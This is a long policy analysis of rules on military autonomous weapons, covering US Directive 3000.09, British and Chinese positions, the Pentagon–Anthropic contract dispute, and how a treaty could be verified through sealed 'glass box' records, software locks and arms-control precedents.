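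The clauses covered manufacturers least. In a November analysis of what the GGE's 2026 report means for the defence industry, HCSS found that the framework as a whole places few direct obligations on companies that develop autonomous capabilities. HCSS called for stronger technical standards and a structured way for industry and independent experts to contribute to future rules.

This is partly normal in international law, because treaties mostly bind states, which then have to regulate their own companies. But the GGE also removed the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons, which would have given governments a reason to regulate those companies. According to a United Nations transcript of the afternoon session on 3 September, Germany said it deeply regretted the deletion and still considered the subject an integral part of future negotiations. The representative of Nottingham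 University argued that a text prohibiting the use of certain weapons should at least ask states not to manufacture them.

That paragraph would not have helped the ambulance families, because the munition could be used lawfully on an emptier road. A more useful duty would require the manufacturer to test its software separately on ambulances and other protected vehicles, give the army the results, and report any fault it finds after the sale. Governments could enforce this by denying the *Boyle* defence to companies that skipped the tests. In the United States, Congress would also have to allow claims that arise from combat, or the families would still lose for the same reason the airliner families did.

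## How far do national rules and contracts already bind?

Governments can regulate their own weapons without a treaty. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a directive first issued in 2012, probably contains the most detailed rules any state has published. It applies to the whole department, from the engineers who design autonomous weapons to the commanders who use them. On several points it is stricter than the text that states adopted in Geneva, but it is an internal order that the department can change.

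### Which American weapons need senior approval

The directive sorts weapons in four steps:

1. It excludes some weapons entirely, including cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator guides by hand.
2. It asks whether the weapon is autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon, whose operator has selected the target or a "specific target group" such as a particular formation of tanks, needs no senior review. A model of tank is too general to count as a specific group.
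3. It exempts certain autonomous weapons. The main exemption is for supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks by firing at objects rather than people. Others cover the supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles and non-lethal measures against equipment, such as jamming.
4. Every other autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third is the under secretary for research at the first stage and the one for acquisition at the second.

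A ship's gun that shoots down missiles under an officer's supervision is therefore exempt. A munition that searches a road for armoured vehicles needs both approvals, because its user has chosen only a type of target.

At the first stage, the officials check that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intends, and that it will stop or ask an operator if it can't. They also check that the design accounts for risks to anything other than the targets, that realistic tests are planned, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, they want the test results, trained operators, a completed legal review and a system for monitoring changes in the weapon's surroundings and data.

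Under the directive, a modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. This list is more helpful than the word "new" in Article 36 because it expressly covers enemy countermeasures, such as putting tyres on tanks to confuse a recogniser. But the directive also requires weapons that engineers can reprogram quickly, so somebody will often have to decide whether an update is substantial.

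### Appropriate levels of human judgement

The directive's best-known requirement is that a weapon's commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic objects that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version makes clear what level is appropriate. The requirement also concerns what the design allows, so a weapon could satisfy it even if its crew approved everything without thinking. Other clauses, however, require the services to train operators and certify that they have done so.

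The directive does not require a person to approve each target. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Defense Department policy. According to a War on the Rocks article by a former member of the office that rewrote the directive, many people in the Pentagon believed it prohibited autonomous weapons, while campaigners suspected the department of stockpiling them.

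The confusion persisted in June 2026, when a Defense Department official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That is hard to reconcile with the directive, which sets out how to approve weapons that attack without further operator input. If the department later fielded such a weapon, critics could quote the official, but the directive contains no rule requiring a human in the loop.

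The directive requires more transparency than the Geneva elements do. The staff concerned must, to an appropriate degree, be able to understand, audit and explain a weapon's technology and the origins of its data. Yet in September 2026 the American delegation wanted to delete the whole Geneva paragraph on predictability, traceability and explainability. The two positions are compatible, because the United States can consider these qualities good policy and still deny that international law requires them. But a policy leaves the department free to decide what "appropriate" means, whereas an international text would give other governments a standard to hold it to.

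### Waivers, enforcement and the overdue update

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a significant loophole, but the waiver covers only the two approvals and the checks that go with them. The separate requirements for testing, legal review and human judgement still apply. However, the waiver clause sets no time limit and does not require the department to announce a waiver.

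The review's effect is difficult to judge from outside. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it (Breaking Defense, 2023). The outlet said this may have been because no proposed weapon had met the criteria or because officials had waived the review. The prospect of a review may also have discouraged the services from proposing weapons that would need one, in which case the rule has been more effective than its record suggests.

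The department itself enforces the directive. Senior officials can refuse approval, and a commander may use a weapon only in ways consistent with its testing and approval. The second rule would have covered the commander in the ambulance example, who ignored the reviewer's limit on traffic. But the directive gives people outside the department, such as a victim's family, no way to challenge an approval.

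Congress has added legally binding reporting duties. A 2023 law requires the department to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and a 2024 law requires annual reports until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These duties do not restrict the weapons themselves.

The directive's future is uncertain. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version.

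### Britain and China

Britain's main rules are in JSP 936, a policy on dependable AI that the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers all military AI, from office software to weapons. That includes software that recommends targets, which the American senior review leaves out. The policy puts into practice five ethical principles from 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. The ministry's main branches must appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and project teams must assess risks throughout a system's life.

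British policy is less exact about weapons themselves. The 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which is about as vague as the American phrase. In 2023, a House of Lords committee asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined. British officials therefore have no equivalent of the American steps for deciding which weapons need extra approval.

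China has no known public equivalent of either document. In its most specific published position, a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. These would be lethal, operate without human intervention throughout their mission, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon needs all five features to be unacceptable, as the paper suggests, adding an off switch would exempt it from the ban. The paper sets no rules for what Chinese commanders or engineers should do with any other autonomous weapon.

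| Question | US Directive 3000.09 | British JSP 936 | China's 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | The Defense Department, with duties for named offices | The Ministry of Defence, with responsible officers | Nobody; it is a proposal |
| What must they do? | Test and review weapons, and get two senior approvals for some | Apply five principles and manage risks | Ban weapons with five features |
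| By what standard? | "Appropriate" judgement, plus a checklist | Broad principles | All five features together |
| How can anyone show a breach? | Internal records and some reports to Congress | Internal records | No method |
| What follows from one? | Refusal of approval, or discipline | Internal correction or discipline | Nothing specified |

Outsiders have a slightly better chance of enforcing the British policy. English courts generally expect a public body to follow its published policy unless it has a good reason not to. A claimant could in principle ask for judicial review, but judges are very reluctant to interfere in military decisions, and the claimant would first have to find out what the ministry had done.

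### Why civilian AI law leaves these weapons out

The European Union's AI Act contains binding versions of several duties that diplomats in Geneva have struggled to agree on. Providers of high-risk systems will have to build in automatic logs, explain to users how to interpret the output, and design the system so that people can oversee and stop it. They will also have to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Regulators will be able to impose large fines.

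None of this applies to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the supplier is a ministry or a private company. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states. The Act's preamble also calls public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force, which leaves the question to the diplomats in Geneva. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, so if an army lent a surveillance drone to the police, the Act could apply to the police work.

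The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, also excludes national defence, because the organisation's 1949 statute places defence outside its remit.

These exclusions exist because the two organisations' powers are limited, not because they found military AI to be safer. The result is still odd, because a company that sells software for screening job applicants will have to give European regulators technical documents that a company selling a target-recognition system to an army will not.

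### Contracts and the Anthropic dispute

A contract can fill some of this gap. A buyer can require logs or a maximum error rate, and a supplier can restrict how the buyer uses its product. A contract names the parties, neither of them can normally change the terms alone, and a court can award damages for a breach. But a supplier will seldom see what an army does with its software on a classified network, and the people the army attacks are not parties to the contract. American federal contracts also usually let the government cancel for its own convenience.

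In 2026 a dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, tested how far a supplier can restrict military use of its AI. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Anthropic refused to drop its terms against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance.

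Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he did not rule them out permanently. The department said it had no plans for either use but that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits. Both arguments have some merit. The manufacturer may know better than anyone how its model fails, and no company has to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe. But elected governments are accountable for wars in a way companies are not, and soldiers could die if a supplier cut off software during an operation.

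Besides ending the contract, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which stopped other defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers. *Anthropic Beat the Pentagon in Court* (Isenberg, 2026) reports that on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful, calling it retaliation for protected speech and "arbitrary and capricious".

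On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority believed the department had sufficient grounds to see Claude's continued integration into its systems as a national security risk. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review. The restrictions the appeals court upheld therefore stayed in place, despite the company's victory in San Francisco. Both cases concerned the designations, so neither settled whether fully autonomous weapons are lawful.

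Other suppliers accepted the department's approach. Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly agreed to allow all lawful uses of its models. OpenAI did too, but published contract language saying that its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The wording is close to Anthropic's term, but the restriction depends on rules that the department itself largely writes. Since Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each target, the clause may rule out very little.

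OpenAI's terms also cited the January 2023 version of the directive for the tests that weapons must pass. That might preserve the testing requirements if the department later weakened the directive, though a court would have to decide how to read the clause. OpenAI said it would provide its models only through the cloud, which may be a more practical limit because a munition without a data link cannot use a model that runs in a distant data centre. But software at a headquarters could still choose targets and send them to the munition before launch.

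Even Anthropic's stricter term left much of the military's use of AI unrestricted. NOTUS writes that Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American war with Iran. If people approved those strikes, a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have covered them, however little time each person had to decide.

The June memorandum makes such restrictions harder to enforce. It requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, disable it, or change it materially without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to waivers of up to a year. A supplier might still get a restriction into a contract, but it could not enforce the restriction by shutting the system off.

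CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* favours government ownership of the software that coordinates drones, partly to protect it from decisions by company executives. Government ownership would make the armed forces less vulnerable to a supplier's refusal but would also remove one of the few outside checks on how they use the software.

### Rules that a government can change by itself

The best argument for national rules is that officials can make them precise and keep them current. Directive 3000.09 specifies which offices a programme manager should ask and what evidence to bring, which the Geneva elements do not. The department revised it in 2023 without needing the consent of Russia or any other country. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months, and a treaty would struggle to keep up with that.

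Regular revision could also close gaps. *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the next version cover any software that can select and engage targets through the weapons it commands, even if the software is not on board one. This makes sense because the choice of target matters more to people nearby than the computer's location. But a broad definition would probably send many more systems to the same three officials, and the services might then ask for more exemptions and waivers.

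The same freedom lets a government remove a safeguard just as quickly, with a single signature. The June memorandum also rescinded a 2024 memorandum by President Biden and its associated guidance, which had forbidden agencies to use AI to remove human control from critical steps in presidential decisions on nuclear weapons. The new memorandum contains no such prohibition in its published text, and it expressly creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Other American policies may still keep people in charge of nuclear weapons.

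A law passed by Congress would be harder to undo. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write the senior review of autonomous weapons into law. Liang reports that the bill would also require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The department would have to keep a register of failures and near misses, and could not use AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of the directive, was not very worried about the next revision because he expects the military to want reliable weapons. But he told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference, for example by passing a law on the human role in using force.

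The House committee's version would mostly have the Pentagon update its own directive and would give it more discretion. Neither version had become law by early December. The Senate draft also keeps the undefined phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the weapons work as expected against a real enemy. The Pentagon proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds in the same year's budget request.

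## Could a treaty be enforced between states?

A treaty would stop a government from rewriting its rules on autonomous weapons by itself, but its rivals would still need to check whether it was complying. *AI Verification*, a 2021 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes a demanding standard set by the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze: each side should be able to detect a militarily significant violation in time to deny the other any benefit from it. Inspectors have come close to this with missiles and chemical weapons, but autonomy is much harder to verify.

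### Why autonomy is hard to inspect

A land-based long-range nuclear missile needs a silo or a very large vehicle, both of which satellites can photograph. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspections a year, in which they counted the warheads on selected missiles. Chemical weapons inspectors can visit a plant, read its records and take samples. Building a secret missile force or nerve-agent plant takes years, so even occasional inspections have a fair chance of finding it.

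An army can quickly add autonomy to a drone. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) considers a drone that already finds and tracks targets but waits for a person's "go" signal before attacking. Making it fully autonomous could take no more than a software switch. The two versions may look identical, and inspecting their code would not help for long, because the army could load different software after the inspectors left. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) concludes that nobody can confirm in advance that an armed drone is unable to attack autonomously.

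Unlike counting missiles, inspecting a weapon's software could also show an enemy how to hide from the weapon. Openness that reassures a rival can also expose weaknesses, and Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman see this trade-off as an important reason why arms control is rare (cited in Lamberth and Scharre, 2023, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*).

Autonomous weapons development may be easier to hide now than in 2013, when Gubrud and Altmann reasonably expected large programmes to be difficult to hide because powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing. Armies have since openly tested semi-autonomous drones in combat, and much of what they learned would also help them develop fully autonomous ones. Simple autonomous weapons hardly need a development programme. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, points out that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball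 turrets at home.

### Sealed records of human control

Gubrud and Altmann therefore propose checking attacks after they happen. Their treaty would require a person to select every target and decide on every attack, and armies would keep evidence that someone had done so:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. Codes, perhaps stored in physical keys, identify the operator and the commander.
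2. A "glass box", a device whose design is public, stores the time of the command and a hash of the record.
3. The station sends the hash to a second glass box on the weapon, which also notes when the weapon fires.
4. An international organisation regularly collects the hashes, while the army keeps the records.
5. Later, the organisation asks for the records of particular attacks and checks that they match the hashes.

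The times show whether the command came before the shot, and the hash on the weapon shows that the weapon was in contact with the station. Altmann would let the organisation choose attacks at random or investigate suspicious ones. The organisation would wait months, though probably not much more than a year, so that the records would no longer help the enemy.

The hashes and the delay protect secrets fairly well. But a year may be too short in a war as long as the one in Ukraine, because old video could show how an army finds its targets.

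Random checks could also work at the scale of a modern war. If 1 per cent of an army's recorded attacks had no valid human command, a random sample of 300 would, as in weapons tests, give about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, whether the army had recorded 100,000 attacks or a million.

But the organisation can only sample attacks that the army has recorded. If a drone returns to base, its glass box would show any shot fired without a command, but a one-way attack drone destroys its box, so an army could leave an autonomous attack out of the records. Altmann suggests that such a weapon send its data to the station just before impact, but admits that the rules for these weapons still need work. An army could also keep unregistered drones with no boxes. Altmann expects the equipment to cost little compared with the weapon, which is true of a large drone but less so of one that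 costs a few hundred dollars. According to Kallenborn, Russia and Ukraine have each fielded more than a million drones.

The records also cannot show whether a person simply approved the machine's target without judging it. Gubrud and Altmann would forbid commanders to rely on the machine to recognize targets, but a video of someone's hands cannot show what that person relied on.

The scheme is designed for a stricter rule than any in the Geneva elements, which do not require a person to choose each target. A munition that searches an area by itself would fail every check. Negotiators could adapt the scheme by having the launch crew deposit a hash of the munition's settings before each flight. Investigators could later ask for the settings and compare them with the place and time of a strike. This would work even for a munition with no data link, but it would reveal a departure from the settings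 only after the munition hit something outside them.

### Software locks, visible features and wreckage

Engineers could try to keep a software inspection valid after the inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre describe devices that alert inspectors whenever an army changes a weapon's code. They warn that a routine improvement on the eve of a war could trigger an alert and convince other states that the army was about to break the treaty. Engineers could also build the code permanently into a chip. An army is unlikely to accept this for the software that recognises targets, which it must be able to update when the enemy changes how its tanks look, for example by putting tyres on them. It might accept it for the part that refuses to fire without a human command. An army that wanted to remove that restriction would then have to replace the chip in thousands of drones, which would take much longer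 than sending out an update.

States could also regulate features that inspectors can see. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that governments worried about swarms of small anti-personnel drones could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software. Several Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile because nobody could easily tell a nuclear-armed missile from a conventional one. A ban based on visible features exposes few secrets and is hard to evade, but it also prohibits weapons that people control. Altmann would have preferred to ban all armed uncrewed vehicles but considers it too late, because around 40 countries had armed drones by 2024.

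Kallenborn recommends examining drones that crash or get shot down in an attack for evidence of autonomy. A drone that cannot receive commands was probably autonomous, and he regards the absence of a specialised AI chip as strong evidence that a drone was not autonomous. Checking for a chip works for drones that recognise images but would miss a simpler radar-hunting weapon like the Harpy. Reactions too fast for a person, or hundreds of drones adapting together to events, would also raise suspicion of autonomy.

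An army can frustrate investigators with encryption or a self-destruct charge. The enemy also usually ends up with the wreckage, and has a motive to accuse. A 2021 United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industries denied that anyone had used it that way, and the public evidence is inconclusive.

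A treaty could send wreckage from a disputed attack to a neutral laboratory and let the accused state respond with its sealed records. That would give honest armies a reason to keep such records, because a record that matched the wreckage could disprove a false accusation.

Declarations would help investigators know what to look for. Altmann suggests that states exchange photographs and dimensions of their remotely controlled weapons, as European states have done for tanks. A treaty could also require states to declare the date of each weapons review and the broad types of target it approved, but not the test results that expose weaknesses. A state could lie, but if it had declared that a munition attacked only radars and one then hit a lorry, it would be expected to explain why.

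### What other weapons treaties achieved

A new inspectorate would go against the trend of the past thirty years. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements concluded between 1817 and 2021. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s but none in the 2000s, and New START expired in February 2026 without a successor.

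The most ambitious model is the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. By July 2023, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had confirmed that members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents they had declared. Syria shows the limits of this success. It joined in 2013 and gave up a large stockpile, but investigators later concluded that its forces had carried out further chemical attacks, including one that killed 43 people in Douma in 2018.

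In 2017 Russia protected Syria by using its UN Security Council veto to stop the renewal of a joint investigation into chemical attacks. OPCW members could act without Russia's consent because they can decide by vote. In 2018 they authorised the organisation to identify attackers, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. That was a mild penalty for killing people with poison gas, but the facts were on record. An inspectorate for autonomous weapons would need similar voting rules, or the first powerful state it investigated would block it. Its job would also be harder, because chemical agents leave traces in soil and blood, whereas an autonomous strike may leave the same crater as a piloted one.

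The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 has no permanent inspectorate. Its members must report on their stockpiles and make breaches by people under their jurisdiction a crime. They have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Campaigners publish an annual *Landmine Monitor*, which Gubrud and Altmann describe as the treaty's de facto verification mechanism. Outsiders can check compliance partly because they can photograph a mine and identify its type.

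Criminal law works best against companies, arms dealers and disobedient soldiers, and is much weaker when the government itself is the suspect. In 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, a fellow member of the Mine Ban Treaty, of laying new mines that had injured Thai soldiers on their border. Cambodia denied it, and a Cambodian court was never likely to resolve the dispute.

Making violations a domestic crime might achieve more for autonomous weapons than it does for mines, because an army needs engineers to write a forbidden attack mode. Gubrud and Altmann would make soldiers and citizens responsible for refusing to take part in violations and for reporting them. If engineers risked prison for writing the code and had legal protection for reporting it, they could reveal violations that no foreign inspector would find. This would work far better in countries with independent courts than in those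 where whistleblowers disappear.

### The withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025. Finland followed on 10 January 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted*, and Poland on 20 February. In *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026), Abramson writes that no humanitarian disarmament treaty has ever lost so many members. The five governments cited the threat from Russia, which never joined and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. Human Rights Watch argues in *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) that leaving puts civilians at unnecessary risk. The treaty had 165 members when the exits began and keeps most of them, but it lost the members that most expected to need mines.

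None of the five broke the treaty, which lets members leave on six months' notice. Ukraine could not do the same, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is at war. In July 2025 it declared the treaty suspended, which the treaty does not provide for. The CCW requires a year's notice and has a similar wartime rule, so a CCW protocol on autonomous weapons would be slightly harder to leave.

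The Ottawa Convention's notice period for withdrawal gives neighbours time to react because a country that has destroyed its mines has to buy or make new ones. LRT's *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025) reports that Lithuania planned to begin talks on acquiring or producing mines only after its exit. A country leaving a treaty on autonomous weapons could have thousands of semi-autonomous drones ready and update them to run in the forbidden mode on the day its obligations ended. Negotiators could reduce that risk by banning the development of that mode as well as its use, but a breach of the development ban would be the hardest to detect.

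### The CCW's thin machinery

The CCW's own protocols are less useful models. States have generally respected its bans on blinding lasers and on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, although neither protocol contains compliance measures. But these bans take little military capability away from an army. Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons of little military value, which is why most states have given up poison gas but the nuclear powers have kept their far more terrible nuclear weapons.

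The amended protocol on mines has more compliance procedures. Its parties must punish serious violations, submit national reports and hold annual conferences, and an expert group discusses questions arising from the reports, but nobody carries out inspections. Meetings of the CCW's parties can also be perfunctory. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* records that their 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes. The organisers had already shortened it to essential decisions, but a body that meets so briefly is poorly placed to question a government about a suspicious strike.

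Lamberth and Scharre think an agreement's legal status matters little to its success and that states comply mainly because they fear retaliation in kind. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Treaties were still useful because they defined restraint for both sides.

Autonomous weapons may break a rule by accident, and an accidental violation can end restraint on both sides. Britain and Germany at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. Then German bombers strayed off target in August 1940 and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and restraint collapsed. A munition that left its search area and struck a town could have the same effect. The other side might accept that nobody had ordered the strike if someone could produce the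 sealed launch settings quickly enough.

Lamberth and Scharre also find that complete bans hold up better in war than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances. This supports banning autonomous weapons that target people, as the Red Cross proposes, rather than imposing a general duty to use suitable control in each context.

### Four routes to an instrument

| Route | Who can block the text? | Would the leading military powers be bound? | Precedent |
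|---|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol | Any party | Only if they accept the text and then join | Explosive remnants of war, 2003 |
| UN General Assembly | No single state | Only those that join | Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 |
| Treaty among willing states | No outsider | Almost certainly not at first | Cluster munitions, 2008 |
| Political declaration | Nobody, since each state decides whether to endorse it | Not legally | Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 |

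A CCW protocol has the best chance of binding the major powers. The United States, Russia and China all joined the CCW's most recent protocol, the 2003 agreement on clearing up unexploded weapons. But the CCW adopts protocols by consensus, so any of them can block one, and in November 2026 the United States and Russia opposed even a mandate to negotiate a treaty. States can also use the consensus rule to block a text for being too weak. In 2011 the United States supported a protocol that would have allowed many cluster munitions, and about 50 states rejected it because it would have undermined the ban that many of them had already joined.

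The General Assembly can adopt a treaty text that failed to win consensus elsewhere. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented a UN conference from adopting the Arms Trade Treaty. Days later, its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same with whatever draft exists in 2028, and could first restore the clauses that the GGE cut. All 193 UN members could take part, including those outside the CCW. The treaty would still bind only the states that later joined it, and a state's vote can be a poor guide to whether it will join. China abstained on the Arms Trade Treaty but joined it in 2020, while the United States voted for it and signed it, then renounced it in 2019.

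Wan and colleagues recommend the third route, modelled on the Oslo process that led to the ban on cluster munitions. In that process, participating states committed to a goal before negotiating, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included campaigners. Some countries are already likely candidates to lead a similar process. JURIST reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push in November for a binding protocol, and four of them were also in the core group of the Oslo process.

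The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the cluster munitions treaty and would almost certainly stay out of one on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* argues that a clear prohibition creates a stigma that can influence even states that do not join. American conduct partly supports this. The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but it hardly used anti-personnel mines in the 25 years after states adopted it, though military reasons may also explain part of that restraint. Yet it gave Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024, so the stigma did not stop it from supplying these weapons when an ally urgently needed them.

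Autonomous weapons would be harder to stigmatize than cluster munitions, because journalists can show readers a bomblet but not a software setting. A treaty might have more influence on states that do not join through trade and alliances. If it barred members from assisting with prohibited weapons, their companies could not knowingly supply parts for them, and American commanders planning joint operations would have to check which weapons their allies could support. This would affect the major powers only if the treaty's members included important suppliers and allies, several of which, such as Britain, have been cautious about a treaty.

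A political declaration is the quickest route. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. It says states should test military AI for clearly defined uses, ensure their own defence staff can audit its design, and be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the revised text of November 2023 left that out. Russia and China have not endorsed it. The declaration mostly repeats existing US policy.

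The United States announced the declaration at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series begun by the Netherlands and South Korea. The summits' own documents have lost support among the major powers. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, backed a general call to action in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the more detailed blueprint from the Seoul summit in 2024. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed that summit's declaration, and the United States and China were not among them.

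Non-binding texts can still matter. Lamberth and Scharre cite the Missile Technology Control Regime, a non-binding arrangement that has limited missile exports since 1987. But other governments may notice missile exports because they cross borders, while a government that endorses the 2023 declaration does not have to show anyone whether its weapons can be switched off. In *Taming the Terminator*, Chang favours combining targeted prohibitions with non-binding measures instead of waiting for a comprehensive treaty. This approach would at least let states begin with the conduct that is easiest to check.

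Altmann's sealed records could be one of those measures. He suggests that states could try them voluntarily before any treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes. A few armies could test the glass boxes on exercises, have a hostile team try to cheat them, and publish how often the team succeeded. The results would provide evidence for judging governments' claims that a treaty is unverifiable.
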